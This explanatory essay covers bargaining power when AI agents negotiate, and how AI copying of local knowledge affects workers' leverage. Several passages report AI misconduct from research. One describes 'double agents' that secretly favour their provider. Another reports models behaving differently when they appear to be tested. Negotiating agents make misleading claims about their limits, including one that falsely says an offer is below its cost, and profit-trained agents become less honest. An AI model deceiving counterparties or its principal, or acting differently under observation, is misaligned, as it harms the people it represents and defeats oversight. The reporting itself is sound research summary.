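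People don't always see this, and organisers can get it wrong too. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google mistakenly claimed that its early advertising auction was strategy-proof.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, sets a stricter standard. At any point where a party might first depart from the honest strategy, the best result it could get by departing must be no better than the worst it could get by staying honest. The sealed auction fails this test. If a bidder values the good at 10, a bid of 12 could win it at a price of zero, for a gain of 10, while an honest bid of 10 could lose and gain nothing. The bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid to see that 12 is never better.

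An auction in which the price rises until one bidder remains passes the test. If a bidder values the item at 10, leaving at a price of 8 yields zero, while staying until 10 can never yield less than zero. Li shows that even someone who cannot reason through every contingency can recognise such a strategy as best. In Li's experiment, repeated in *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021), people bid closer to the best strategy when the price rose openly than when they submitted sealed bids.

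Boston's old school admissions system favored families who knew how to rank schools strategically. Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, and considered lower choices only if it had places left. Suppose Ann and Cal both prefer school A to B and B to C, and each school has one place. Ben has priority at A, and Ann has priority over Cal at B. Ann honestly ranks A first and loses it to Ben. Cal, whose parents understand the system, ranks B first and gets it, so Ann ends up at C. The strategy-proof system that Boston later adopted lets a school replace a child it has provisionally accepted with one who has higher priority, so Ann would get B and Cal would get C.

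Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, prove the general result that families who rank schools honestly under the old system lose priority to those who plan. No planner would do better under the new system than in the old system's best outcome for planners. This result depends on how schools order applicants. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, find that when many children share the same priority, large numbers of honest families can prefer the old system, and many planners can prefer the new one.

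Boston's school committee could change the rules because it ran the admissions. A small supplier has no such power over a manufacturer, so the rules would have to come from a law, an industry body or a marketplace with reason to keep small suppliers. Someone must also check that the stronger party follows the rules. In a sealed second-price auction, a seller who receives bids of 10 and 6 can tell the winner that the second bid was 9.90 and charge 9.90 instead of 6. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2017) study sellers who can cheat in any way that no single bidder would detect. Among the revenue-maximising auctions they consider, the rising-price auction is the only strategy-proof one that gives the seller no reason to cheat.

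A stronger party may refuse such rules because it profits from its skill. The seller in the luring example would give up $400 by accepting a fixed price. The seller might still agree if buyers would otherwise stay away, or if committing to a price would stop them from waiting for discounts.

### An agent of one's own

A weaker party might instead get its own AI agent. The agent can help without matching the opponent in every respect, though a weaker model may still get worse prices. A buyer with one of the improved learning algorithms is safe from luring even if the seller is a much better strategist. An agent can also make good rules easier to use. Shahidi and colleagues point out that strategy-proof matching has been rare partly because people struggle to rank many options, which an agent could do for them.

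The agent must also be loyal. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn of "double agents" that appear to serve the user while favouring "shadow principals", such as the agent's provider, a platform or an advertiser. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a platform from agents that the platform provides. The platform's agent is easy to use and may have better data, but it can steer users towards the platform's preferred options. A user's own agent is likely to be more loyal, but the platform may restrict its access.

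An agent's provider and the firm using it can have different interests even if neither deceives the other. Suppose the pump-seal firm's agent comes from a provider that charges 2% of the price of each completed deal. The manufacturer offers $75,000, and the agent could hold out for $80,000 at some risk of losing the order. Success would raise the provider's fee from $1,500 to $1,600, so holding out benefits the provider only if the risk is below about 6%. A low-cost firm would raise its profit after the fee from $13,500 to $18,400, so it should accept a risk of up to about 27%. If the risk is between about 6% and 27%, an agent that serves its provider will accept $75,000 even though the firm would do better to hold out.

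The firm would find this hard to detect, because it sees the price it got but not the price a loyal agent would have got. Stocker and Lehr call for systems that measure the results of bargaining between agents. Trial negotiations could help, but Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they had signs of being tested. The firm could also pay the provider a share of the firm's profit instead of a share of the price, to bring their interests closer together. But the provider would need to know the firm's costs to calculate that share, and it might also work for the manufacturer.

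## What happens when AI agents bargain with private information?

In theory, a seller that knows the most a buyer would pay and keeps its own minimum secret should get most of the surplus. AI agents in that position have often got less than half of it.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had two copies of the same model haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same moment, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. For rice, the seller's reservation price was somewhere between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always worth making. The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price. An agent that did not know it knew only the range. They tested five models, with 80 negotiations per condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing the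 seller, kept these shares of the surplus, with failed deals counted as zero:

| | Buyer knows the seller's limit | Buyer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Seller knows the buyer's limit | 48% | 29% |
| Seller does not | 68% | 47% |

Keeping its limit secret hurt the seller, whether or not it knew the buyer's limit. A seller that knew the buyer's limit kept 48% when the buyer also knew the seller's, but only 29% when the buyer did not. Knowing the buyer's limit also hurt the seller, by about 20 points whether or not the buyer knew the seller's. The other four models showed the same pattern, as buyers and as sellers, although some of the differences were small.

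The opening offers explain much of this. An agent that did not know the other side's limit opened near the favourable end of the range, and about two-thirds of the time the other side would have taken a loss by accepting. When both sides knew both limits, this happened only 5–7% of the time. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.80, the buyer's is $2.60, and the seller opens at $2.50. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's limit might open at $1.30. If the two concede at the same pace, they meet at $1.90, and the seller gets 10 cents of the 80-cent surplus. A buyer that knows the limit might open at $1.85 instead, in which case they meet at about $2.18 and the seller gets 38 cents.

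When agents knew both sides' limits and their opponent did not, they also opened less aggressively and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible and were keen to reach it. They still tried to mislead their opponents, but this did not get them a better price. Another model rated the honesty of their claims about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness at their own expense). The claims averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

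A more capable seller that knew the buyer's limit could avoid this problem by opening exactly as an uninformed seller would. If the buyer responded as before, that alone would raise the seller's share from 29% to 47%. The result therefore reflects a weakness in the models that developers have an obvious reason to fix. The experiment's design may also exaggerate the result. Every negotiation paired a model with itself. The ranges also never overlapped, so each side could work out that a deal was possible, which made an extreme opening offer fairly safe.

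### Priorities are different from limits

An agent can know the other side's priorities without knowing how much the other side will concede. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. They scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal. Giving the seller the buyer's list lowered the seller's average from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is probably real. A buyer that received the seller's list gained only 0.016.

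The models understood the lists, and by the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers had correctly identified the seller's priorities more than 70% of the time in the reasoning they wrote before each offer. But sellers used the information mainly to please the buyer, giving up the vehicle type or interior they preferred without getting a higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much each cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted for it. This did not make deals more efficient, and informed pairs failed to agree 20% of the time instead of 13%.

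This suggests that a weaker party may be fairly safe telling the other side what matters most to it, and can even benefit, as long as it keeps its reservation price hidden. The pump-seal firm could say that it cares more about steady orders than about fast payment without revealing its costs. But these negotiators ran on Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have surpassed both, and a better strategist would demand something in return for steady orders.

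### When agents do exploit what they know

Knowing the other side's value can raise an agent's earnings when the agent makes a final offer. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In their shortest bargaining game, one side names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. For all ten models, sellers making the offer earned more when they knew the buyer's exact value than when they knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the offer, knowing the buyer's value did not raise sellers' earnings for nine of the ten models. When both sides knew all the figures, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97% of the surplus if they made the offer and less than 1% if the buyer did.

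Longer talks made the split more even for most models. With six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 75% when they started and 33% when the buyer did. Grok 4.7 sellers still took 99% when they started. The researchers also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers submitted prices simultaneously. With each of the four models they tested this way, giving only one side exact figures raised that side's share.

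These results fit the theory better than the rice experiment does, partly because the rules were different. When agents could keep revising their offers, an extreme opening offer moved the price against them, while an agent with a single offer could set the price exactly at the other side's limit. A pump-seal firm whose costs are known is therefore most at risk when the manufacturer's agent can refuse to negotiate over its price.

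Training can also teach an agent to exploit its opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own profit, in negotiations where it knew both sides' price limits and its untrained opponent did not. A trained buyer moved the average price in its own favour by 45% of the surplus. A trained seller moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers that used to keep 63% of the surplus now lost money on average. The buyers could have refused these deals but failed to recognise that they were bad.

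The trained agents also became less honest, although the reward did not depend on honesty. Trained buyers' price advantage seems to have come from their messages, since it disappeared when the researchers removed them. Trained sellers relied on extreme offers and closed fewer deals than before. When one trained model played both sides, prices favoured the seller, more deals failed, and in one version the total gain fell from 90% to 83% of the available surplus.

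Qwen3-8B is far weaker than the leading models, and unlike them it had not done worse with more information before training. The experiment therefore does not prove that training would remove that weakness from a leading model, but such training is becoming easier. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, built a simulator that separates binding offers from ordinary messages, so software can score each negotiation automatically. They used it to run 15,000 negotiations among five leading models and to train open models to bargain.

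Telling AI agents to behave well may not be enough to prevent exploitation. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study several ways agents take advantage of others, including using privileged knowledge of a counterpart's constraints to take as much of the surplus as possible. They find that warnings and appeals to fairness often fail when agents gain from exploitation and nothing in the environment prevents it.

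### Creating value and dividing it

A skilled agent can make a deal worth more without taking a larger share of it. Liang and Xu tested both abilities in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two sides have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The best contract creates an expected surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

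In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of itself. They nearly always reached agreement, and they captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. They took three rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. This delay caused large losses, but their size depends on the discount factors the researchers wrote into the prompts. Some of these made a gain worth only 40% as much if it came one round later. Since software can exchange offers in seconds, a real company may lose much less from delay.

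More capable models created more value. Flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus and baseline models 91.0%. In 19.2% of the baseline models' negotiations, one side accepted a contract on which it could expect to lose money, which its instructions forbade. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that do not reason step by step. When flagships from different providers faced each other, they made three such deals in 1,440 negotiations, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

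Newer models can still accept prices that lose them money. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to do so in 8 of the 90 negotiations where it had no information about the other side's value or cost. A safeguard blocked the trades. In most such cases, the model tried to accept after writing in its reasoning that it should refuse. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, which may have contributed. A small firm would be wise to have an ordinary program check every contract against the firm's reservation price before its agent can accept.

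Capability was a poorer predictor of who got the larger share. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Against other providers' flagships, Gemini-3-Pro did best, keeping 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max, though highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller. A firm that picks an agent by its score on general tests may therefore get a poor negotiator for its side. Liang and Xu could not determine what in the models' training produced the differences between models.

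Patience affected the division more than any other factor that the main experiment varied. Each prompt stated both sides' discount factors. Buyers averaged 71% of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40% when they were much less patient. With ideal bargainers, these shares would have been about 91% and 13%. The models therefore divided the surplus more evenly than ideal bargainers would have, which protected the impatient side.

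Patience accounts for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the experiment's four main factors explain, but those factors together explain only 15% of all the variation. Whether demand was high or low explains just 0.3%. Every buyer had a secret, so these figures don't measure what secrecy was worth to the buyer.

Liang and Xu point out that a firm can choose how patient to make its agent, regardless of what delay actually costs the firm. The pump-seal firm could tell its agent to bargain as if the firm could wait all year. In the experiment, however, the seller's agent was given the buyer's discount factor as a fact. A manufacturer would have no reason to believe the firm's figure, particularly if it could see that the firm was short of cash. The manufacturer could also make its own agent just as patient.

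Giving agents more information about each other can also reduce the total gain. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, revealing everyone's exact values and costs, instead of only their order, lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gain fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many profitable trades failed.

When two agents swapped goods, the effect of knowing each other's exact values, rather than just their rankings, depended on the model and on how complicated the trade was. With two kinds of goods, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gain when each side knew only how the other ranked the goods, and 90.8% when it knew the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values. With ten kinds of goods, exact values raised the total gain for nine of the ten models, because good swaps were harder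 to find. So a weaker party may lose little by revealing only a ranking in a simple trade, but doing so in a complicated trade can reduce the total gain.

### What a stronger agent is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what prices. Their agents then negotiated for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In the version whose deals were honored, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

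Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across the four versions. On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. Since the average price was about $20, a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12–13% of the price of a typical item. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them.

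These price differences do not show how the agents divided the surplus, which depends on what each item was worth to the buyer and the seller. The participants were also colleagues trading for small sums, and the market was not especially competitive. Liang and Xu's experiment does measure each side's share of the surplus. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35%, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 38%. A GPT-5-mini seller got 48% against a GPT-5.2 buyer and 58% against a GPT-5-mini buyer. The weaker agent was at a disadvantage in both roles but still got a substantial share. However, the difference in capability between these two models is much smaller than that between an ordinary person and a far more capable agent.

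Other evidence suggests a smaller cost. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. It also describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Keeping the budget secret would not have helped that buyer, because the agent ignored it.

Telling an agent to be tough may not make up for a weaker model. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. In the later Project Swap, Anthropic also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The largest test of instructions is the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had 286 entrants. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents achieved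 better outcomes, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. The agents' opponents were also language models, and an agent trained only for profit might respond to warmth differently.

### What agents give away about their own side

An agent can reveal its principal's private information by making a sensible offer. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers that made the first offer asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, close to the most profitable quantities of 80 and 40. The first offer therefore usually revealed whether demand was high or low. High-demand buyers could have asked for less to pass as low-demand ones, but their written reasoning showed this intention in only about 14% of their turns.

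The buyers lost little by revealing this information in their offers. They got 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did, so sellers seem to have made little use of the information. That may not continue, because a seller's agent needs no special skill to tell an order for 78 units from one for 42.

Direct measurements of such leaks are scarce beyond Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment. Anthropic warns that people might trick agents into revealing information they shouldn't, but in two exchanges from Project Deal, agents volunteered it. One agent, looking for a bicycle, announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller asked for $75, and they settled on $65. Everyone in the market had a $100 budget, so the figure was already known, but the post revealed that the buyer was willing to spend all of it on a bicycle. Another agent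 offered $3 for some ping-pong balls and added that its user had allowed it to buy something for under $5.

An agent can also lose a profitable deal by trying too hard to hide its private information. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer believed the claim and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused again, and both got nothing.

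### People against agents

Nearly all this evidence comes from models bargaining with other models. *PieArena* is one of the few projects with much data on people. It includes 167 human negotiation sessions at a business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that the project's agents outperform trained Yale MBAs. Liang and Xu describe a study by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The AI suppliers behaved much as human ones do, but needed to be told their minimum acceptable profit to bargain consistently.

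Unlike MBA students, the owner of a pump-seal firm may have no training in negotiation. The owner might still do better against a strong agent than a weak model does, for example by walking away from an insulting offer or checking a price with a competitor. But the owner might also reveal the firm's costs in a friendly conversation. Experiments between models cannot show which effect is larger.

They may not even predict how the next models will treat each other. Developers could train agents not to bargain softly when they know the other side's limit, and not to lean towards an even split. A very impatient buyer that now gets 40% of the surplus would then get closer to the 13% that theory predicts. The advantages of making the final offer and of being able to wait are more likely to last, because they come from the rules of the negotiation and the principals' circumstances.

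## Does local and practical knowledge still give leverage once AI can copy it?

People can have bargaining power even when the other side knows the least they would accept. A café manager who knows what her neighbourhood eats, and when, can ask for a share of the profit because the owner cannot earn it without her. She keeps that leverage if an AI agent works out the lowest offer she would take, but loses it if an AI system learns what she knows about the neighbourhood.

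Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central authority could collect all the facts about particular times and places, such as which machine stands idle or which half-empty ships a shipper can earn a living from. Such facts keep changing, and statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, though a decision may depend on those differences. Others can therefore benefit from this knowledge only by leaving the decision to the person who has it or getting that person's active cooperation. Hayek was arguing against central planning, but people whose cooperation others need can also charge for it.

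### What it is worth to be needed

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a tycoon would pay 240 for gourmet meals on a yacht. A chef must first spend 100 learning the cuisine, a skill that is useless elsewhere, and the parties cannot write a contract in advance. The yacht also needs a skipper, who is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three have to agree and each gets 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so the chef does not learn. If the tycoon owns it, the tycoon and the chef can replace the skipper and get 120 each, so the chef learns. No one in the example has private information, and the shares depend only on who can stop the others from going ahead.

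For more complicated cases, Hart and Moore use the Shapley value. If the parties arrive one at a time, each adds some amount to what those already present can earn. A party's share is the average of that amount over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose the manager's knowledge and the owner's premises earn 100 together and nothing apart. Whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 100, so each gets the average, 50. If an imperfect copy of the knowledge lets the owner earn 90 alone, the manager still adds nothing when she arrives first but only 10 when she arrives second, so her share falls to 5. The Nash split gives the same answer, with 90 as the owner's outside option.

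If the owner has no copy but two managers hold the same knowledge, a manager adds 100 only if he or she joins after the owner and before the other manager. This happens in one of the six possible orders.

| Who has the knowledge | Owner earns alone | Owner's share | Each manager's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Two managers | 0 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Nine managers | 0 | 90 | 1.1 |
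| One manager, and the owner has a copy | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Two managers, and the owner has a copy | 90 | 96.7 | 1.7 |

The Shapley value gives the two managers a fairly generous share. An owner who could make them compete with each other might pay them almost nothing, but if they withheld their knowledge jointly, they would get 50 between them.

One manager can also sell what both of them know. If the owner gets his copy by recording the first manager at work, each manager loses 15 and the owner gains 30, so he can pay the first manager slightly more than 15 and the second nothing. If each manager expects the other to sell, both will accept much less, because refusing would no longer protect what they know. The buyers whose purchase records revealed each other's values faced the same problem.

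### When headquarters can own the knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use Hart and Moore's method to re-examine Hayek's argument. In their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. The managers cannot team up without headquarters. Each café's premises and local knowledge are useless without each other. The parties first agree on who owns what, then put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes, and finally divide the proceeds by the Shapley value.

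Suppose first that the knowledge is inalienable, so that only the manager can hold it. Headquarters cannot use the premises without her, so owning them gives it no extra reason to make an effort, but owning them does give her one. Say an extra week of learning would raise the café's earnings by $1,200 if she works with headquarters and by $600 if she runs the café alone. If headquarters owns the premises, she gets half of the $1,200, or $600. If she owns them, in the model she also gets half of the $600 she could add alone, for a total of $900, so she is willing to work harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that in this case total surplus is higher when managers own their premises, which supports Hayek's view that the person with the knowledge should be in control.

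Once AI makes the knowledge alienable, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the premises. It can then plan menus, deliveries and staff for all the cafés together. Let λ be the factor by which this coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the fraction of that return she could get alone. Central ownership is sure to produce a larger surplus if

λ > 1 + 3α.

In the café example, α is 0.5, so coordination has to multiply the return by more than 2.5. If the manager alone could get only a tenth of the return, a factor above 1.3 would be enough. Central ownership may also be better at lower values of λ if headquarters' own effort matters a lot.

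Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés, with α still at 0.5, the required factor is about 15 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, 3 if it can handle 50, and 1.5 if it can handle all 100. AI that reads every till receipt and staff rota therefore favours headquarters, even if it uses only information that people could already have written down.

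These conditions concern the size of the total surplus, and the manager can end up with less even when it grows. She might be paid for what she gives up, since the parties choose the ownership arrangement together, but she can bargain over that payment only if headquarters needs her consent. Headquarters may not need it if it owns the café where she works and the till records every sale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect that people may lose bargaining power and have less reason to invest in their skills.

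Some retailers were making shop-level decisions at headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make one. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

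The two company histories fit the model well, because in both cases headquarters took over decisions that had depended on local knowledge. The growth of large retailers is weaker evidence. Chains also grow because they buy in bulk or acquire competitors, and their market share does not measure store managers' share of the profit.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that still favour local control. People may be better than AI at reading faces or handling situations for which there is little data. A distant controller can be too slow. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act alone. Laws may require a licensed doctor or pilot, and people may simply want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the gaps in ability to shrink as AI improves. Signal delays will remain, but the local decision-maker they call for can be a machine. Only the legal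 requirements and people's preferences reliably keep a person involved.

### Copying headquarters

AI can also copy headquarters' knowledge for local owners. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for example, is at headquarters, while many local decisions already follow a manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it.

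Suppose a café owner who runs her own premises can earn 60 alone and 100 as part of a franchise. Her Shapley share is 80. If AI lets her earn 90 alone, her share rises to 95. But a manager who does not own the premises earns nothing alone, however much of headquarters' knowledge she has, so AI does not raise her share.

Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did, provided that AI developers keep competing and rules allow open models. By late 2024, 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. His other examples, Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, show that millions of small sellers can make their own decisions with tools that only large firms used to have. They are less reassuring about the sellers' share of the gains, because a seller who cannot reach customers without the platform needs its consent, much as the chef needed the skipper's.

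Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that copying headquarters' knowledge could allow decentralisation where it was impossible before. But they think headquarters would still have the advantage where cafés gain a lot from coordination and could do little alone. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how often cafés are in that position, which neither has measured. A café owner with her own lease and regular customers has a good chance of benefiting from AI, and a much better one than the manager of a shop in a chain.

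### Learning from people at work

Know-how that its holder cannot put into words used to be hard to copy. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) retells the story of Matsushita engineers who were designing a home bread-making machine in 1985. The dough baked unevenly, and X-rays comparing it with a professional baker's dough did not reveal why. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months as an apprentice to the head baker at the Osaka International Hotel and learned how he stretched and twisted the dough. After another year of work, the machine could reproduce his technique, which he never had to explain.

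Machine learning can do the same without an apprentice, because it learns from examples instead of stated rules. Once one model has the skill, other machines can get it by copying the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The cost of copying a skill matters as much as the ability to copy it. Matsushita could afford to spend more than a year on one baker because it planned to sell his technique in a mass-market product. Cheap recording and training make it worthwhile to copy far more ordinary skills.

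The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested what to say to customers. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers became faster and better. The most skilled and experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. In the study's 2023 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the evidence suggested the assistant passed on the better workers' unwritten knowledge.

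This is like the café example, but with many managers. If the assistant gives a new worker much of an expert's skill, the employer needs any particular expert less. But the results are about productivity, so they don't show whether the experts' pay or bargaining power fell. The quality of the experts' work fell slightly, which suggests that the assistant's copy of their skill was worse than the original. However, this was an early assistant, and current models are far better.

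*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, suggests that the effects of such help can last after the AI stops giving it. It reports that workers whose assistant helped them diagnose a problem and propose a solution also responded faster later in the conversation, when the assistant was no longer running, and that customers wrote less in these chats.

Employers have also begun to record work to train AI. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record its American employees' keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements, and take occasional screenshots. According to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), an internal memo told employees that they could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work". Meta wanted its AI agents to learn routine skills such as choosing from drop-down menus.

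Employees could not opt out at first, and some feared they were training their replacements. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that Meta halted the programme on 22 June, after it emerged that anyone at the company could read sensitive data from it. The programme was still suspended two months later and would be voluntary if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any models on the data.

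The petition won concessions, but only a leak stopped the recording. A single employee who refused would have had almost no leverage, because thousands of others use drop-down menus in the same way. Meta also designed the programme so that employees would supply the data through their ordinary work, which left them no separate transaction in which to name a price.

### Will anyone still learn?

Copying can remove the reason to learn a skill. Suppose the tycoon could copy 90% of the chef's skill as soon as the chef had learned it. The tycoon could then earn 216 without the chef, and the chef would get half of the remaining 24. Nobody would spend 100 on training to earn 12, so the meals worth 240 would never be made. To get them, the tycoon would have to pay for the training in advance.

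AI can discourage learning even if it copies nothing from the learner. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. People who study their own case also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they ignore this benefit when they decide how much to study. When an AI agent gives good advice on the particular case, people have less reason to study, so they study less and the shared knowledge shrinks.

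In the model, X measures how precise general knowledge is, E is what everyone's study adds in one period, and D is the uncertainty that arises as the world changes. The next period's precision, X′, is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D.

If D is 0.1 and E is 5, X can stay at 5 indefinitely, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI advice reduces E to 2.5 and E stays there, X settles at about 3.9. But when people understand less about such cases in general, they have less reason to study a particular one, so E falls again and X falls further.

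General knowledge can disappear entirely only if people study much less when the reward for studying falls. The model's condition on the cost of effort implies that, when little knowledge is left, a 1% fall in the reward must reduce study by more than 4%. If it does, a sufficiently accurate AI agent makes general knowledge collapse from any starting point. More accurate advice can therefore make people worse off in the long run, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider making it deliberately less precise. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

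Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that programmers became less active on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow because they asked AI instead. This supports the claim that people share less, but not the prediction that knowledge will collapse. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. The second objection is serious because AI has already helped scientists design new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues mention. When they let AI generate some knowledge in their model, general knowledge still collapses, but not to zero.

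If fewer people learn a skill, those who have it could gain or lose bargaining power. They become harder to replace, as in the café example, where a manager's share rises from 16.7 to 50 when the only other person with her knowledge leaves. But this helps her only if the owner still needs somebody who knows the neighbourhood. If AI can do the job almost as well, her knowledge becomes rarer but not more valuable.

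### What is still hard to copy

Knowledge that changes quickly protects its holder only if the other side cannot keep collecting it. Suppose the café owner's copy is worth 90 today but loses a tenth of its remaining value every month, while the manager keeps up with the neighbourhood. The manager's share is 5 now, 26 after six months and 37 after a year. If the owner's system receives every sale as it happens, the copy stays at 90 and the manager's share stays at 5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that detailed sales data now give Walmart's headquarters knowledge that Hayek would have expected only a local shopkeeper to have. But sales data do not record what customers wanted and could not find, or a rumour that the factory down the road is about to close. The manager has an advantage as long as she hears such things first and can choose whether to pass them on.

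A single system for the whole chain may also lose some of what the cafés know. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the results back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This gives independent cafés a reason to pool their knowledge in a system of their own, though a chain could also run a separate system for each district.

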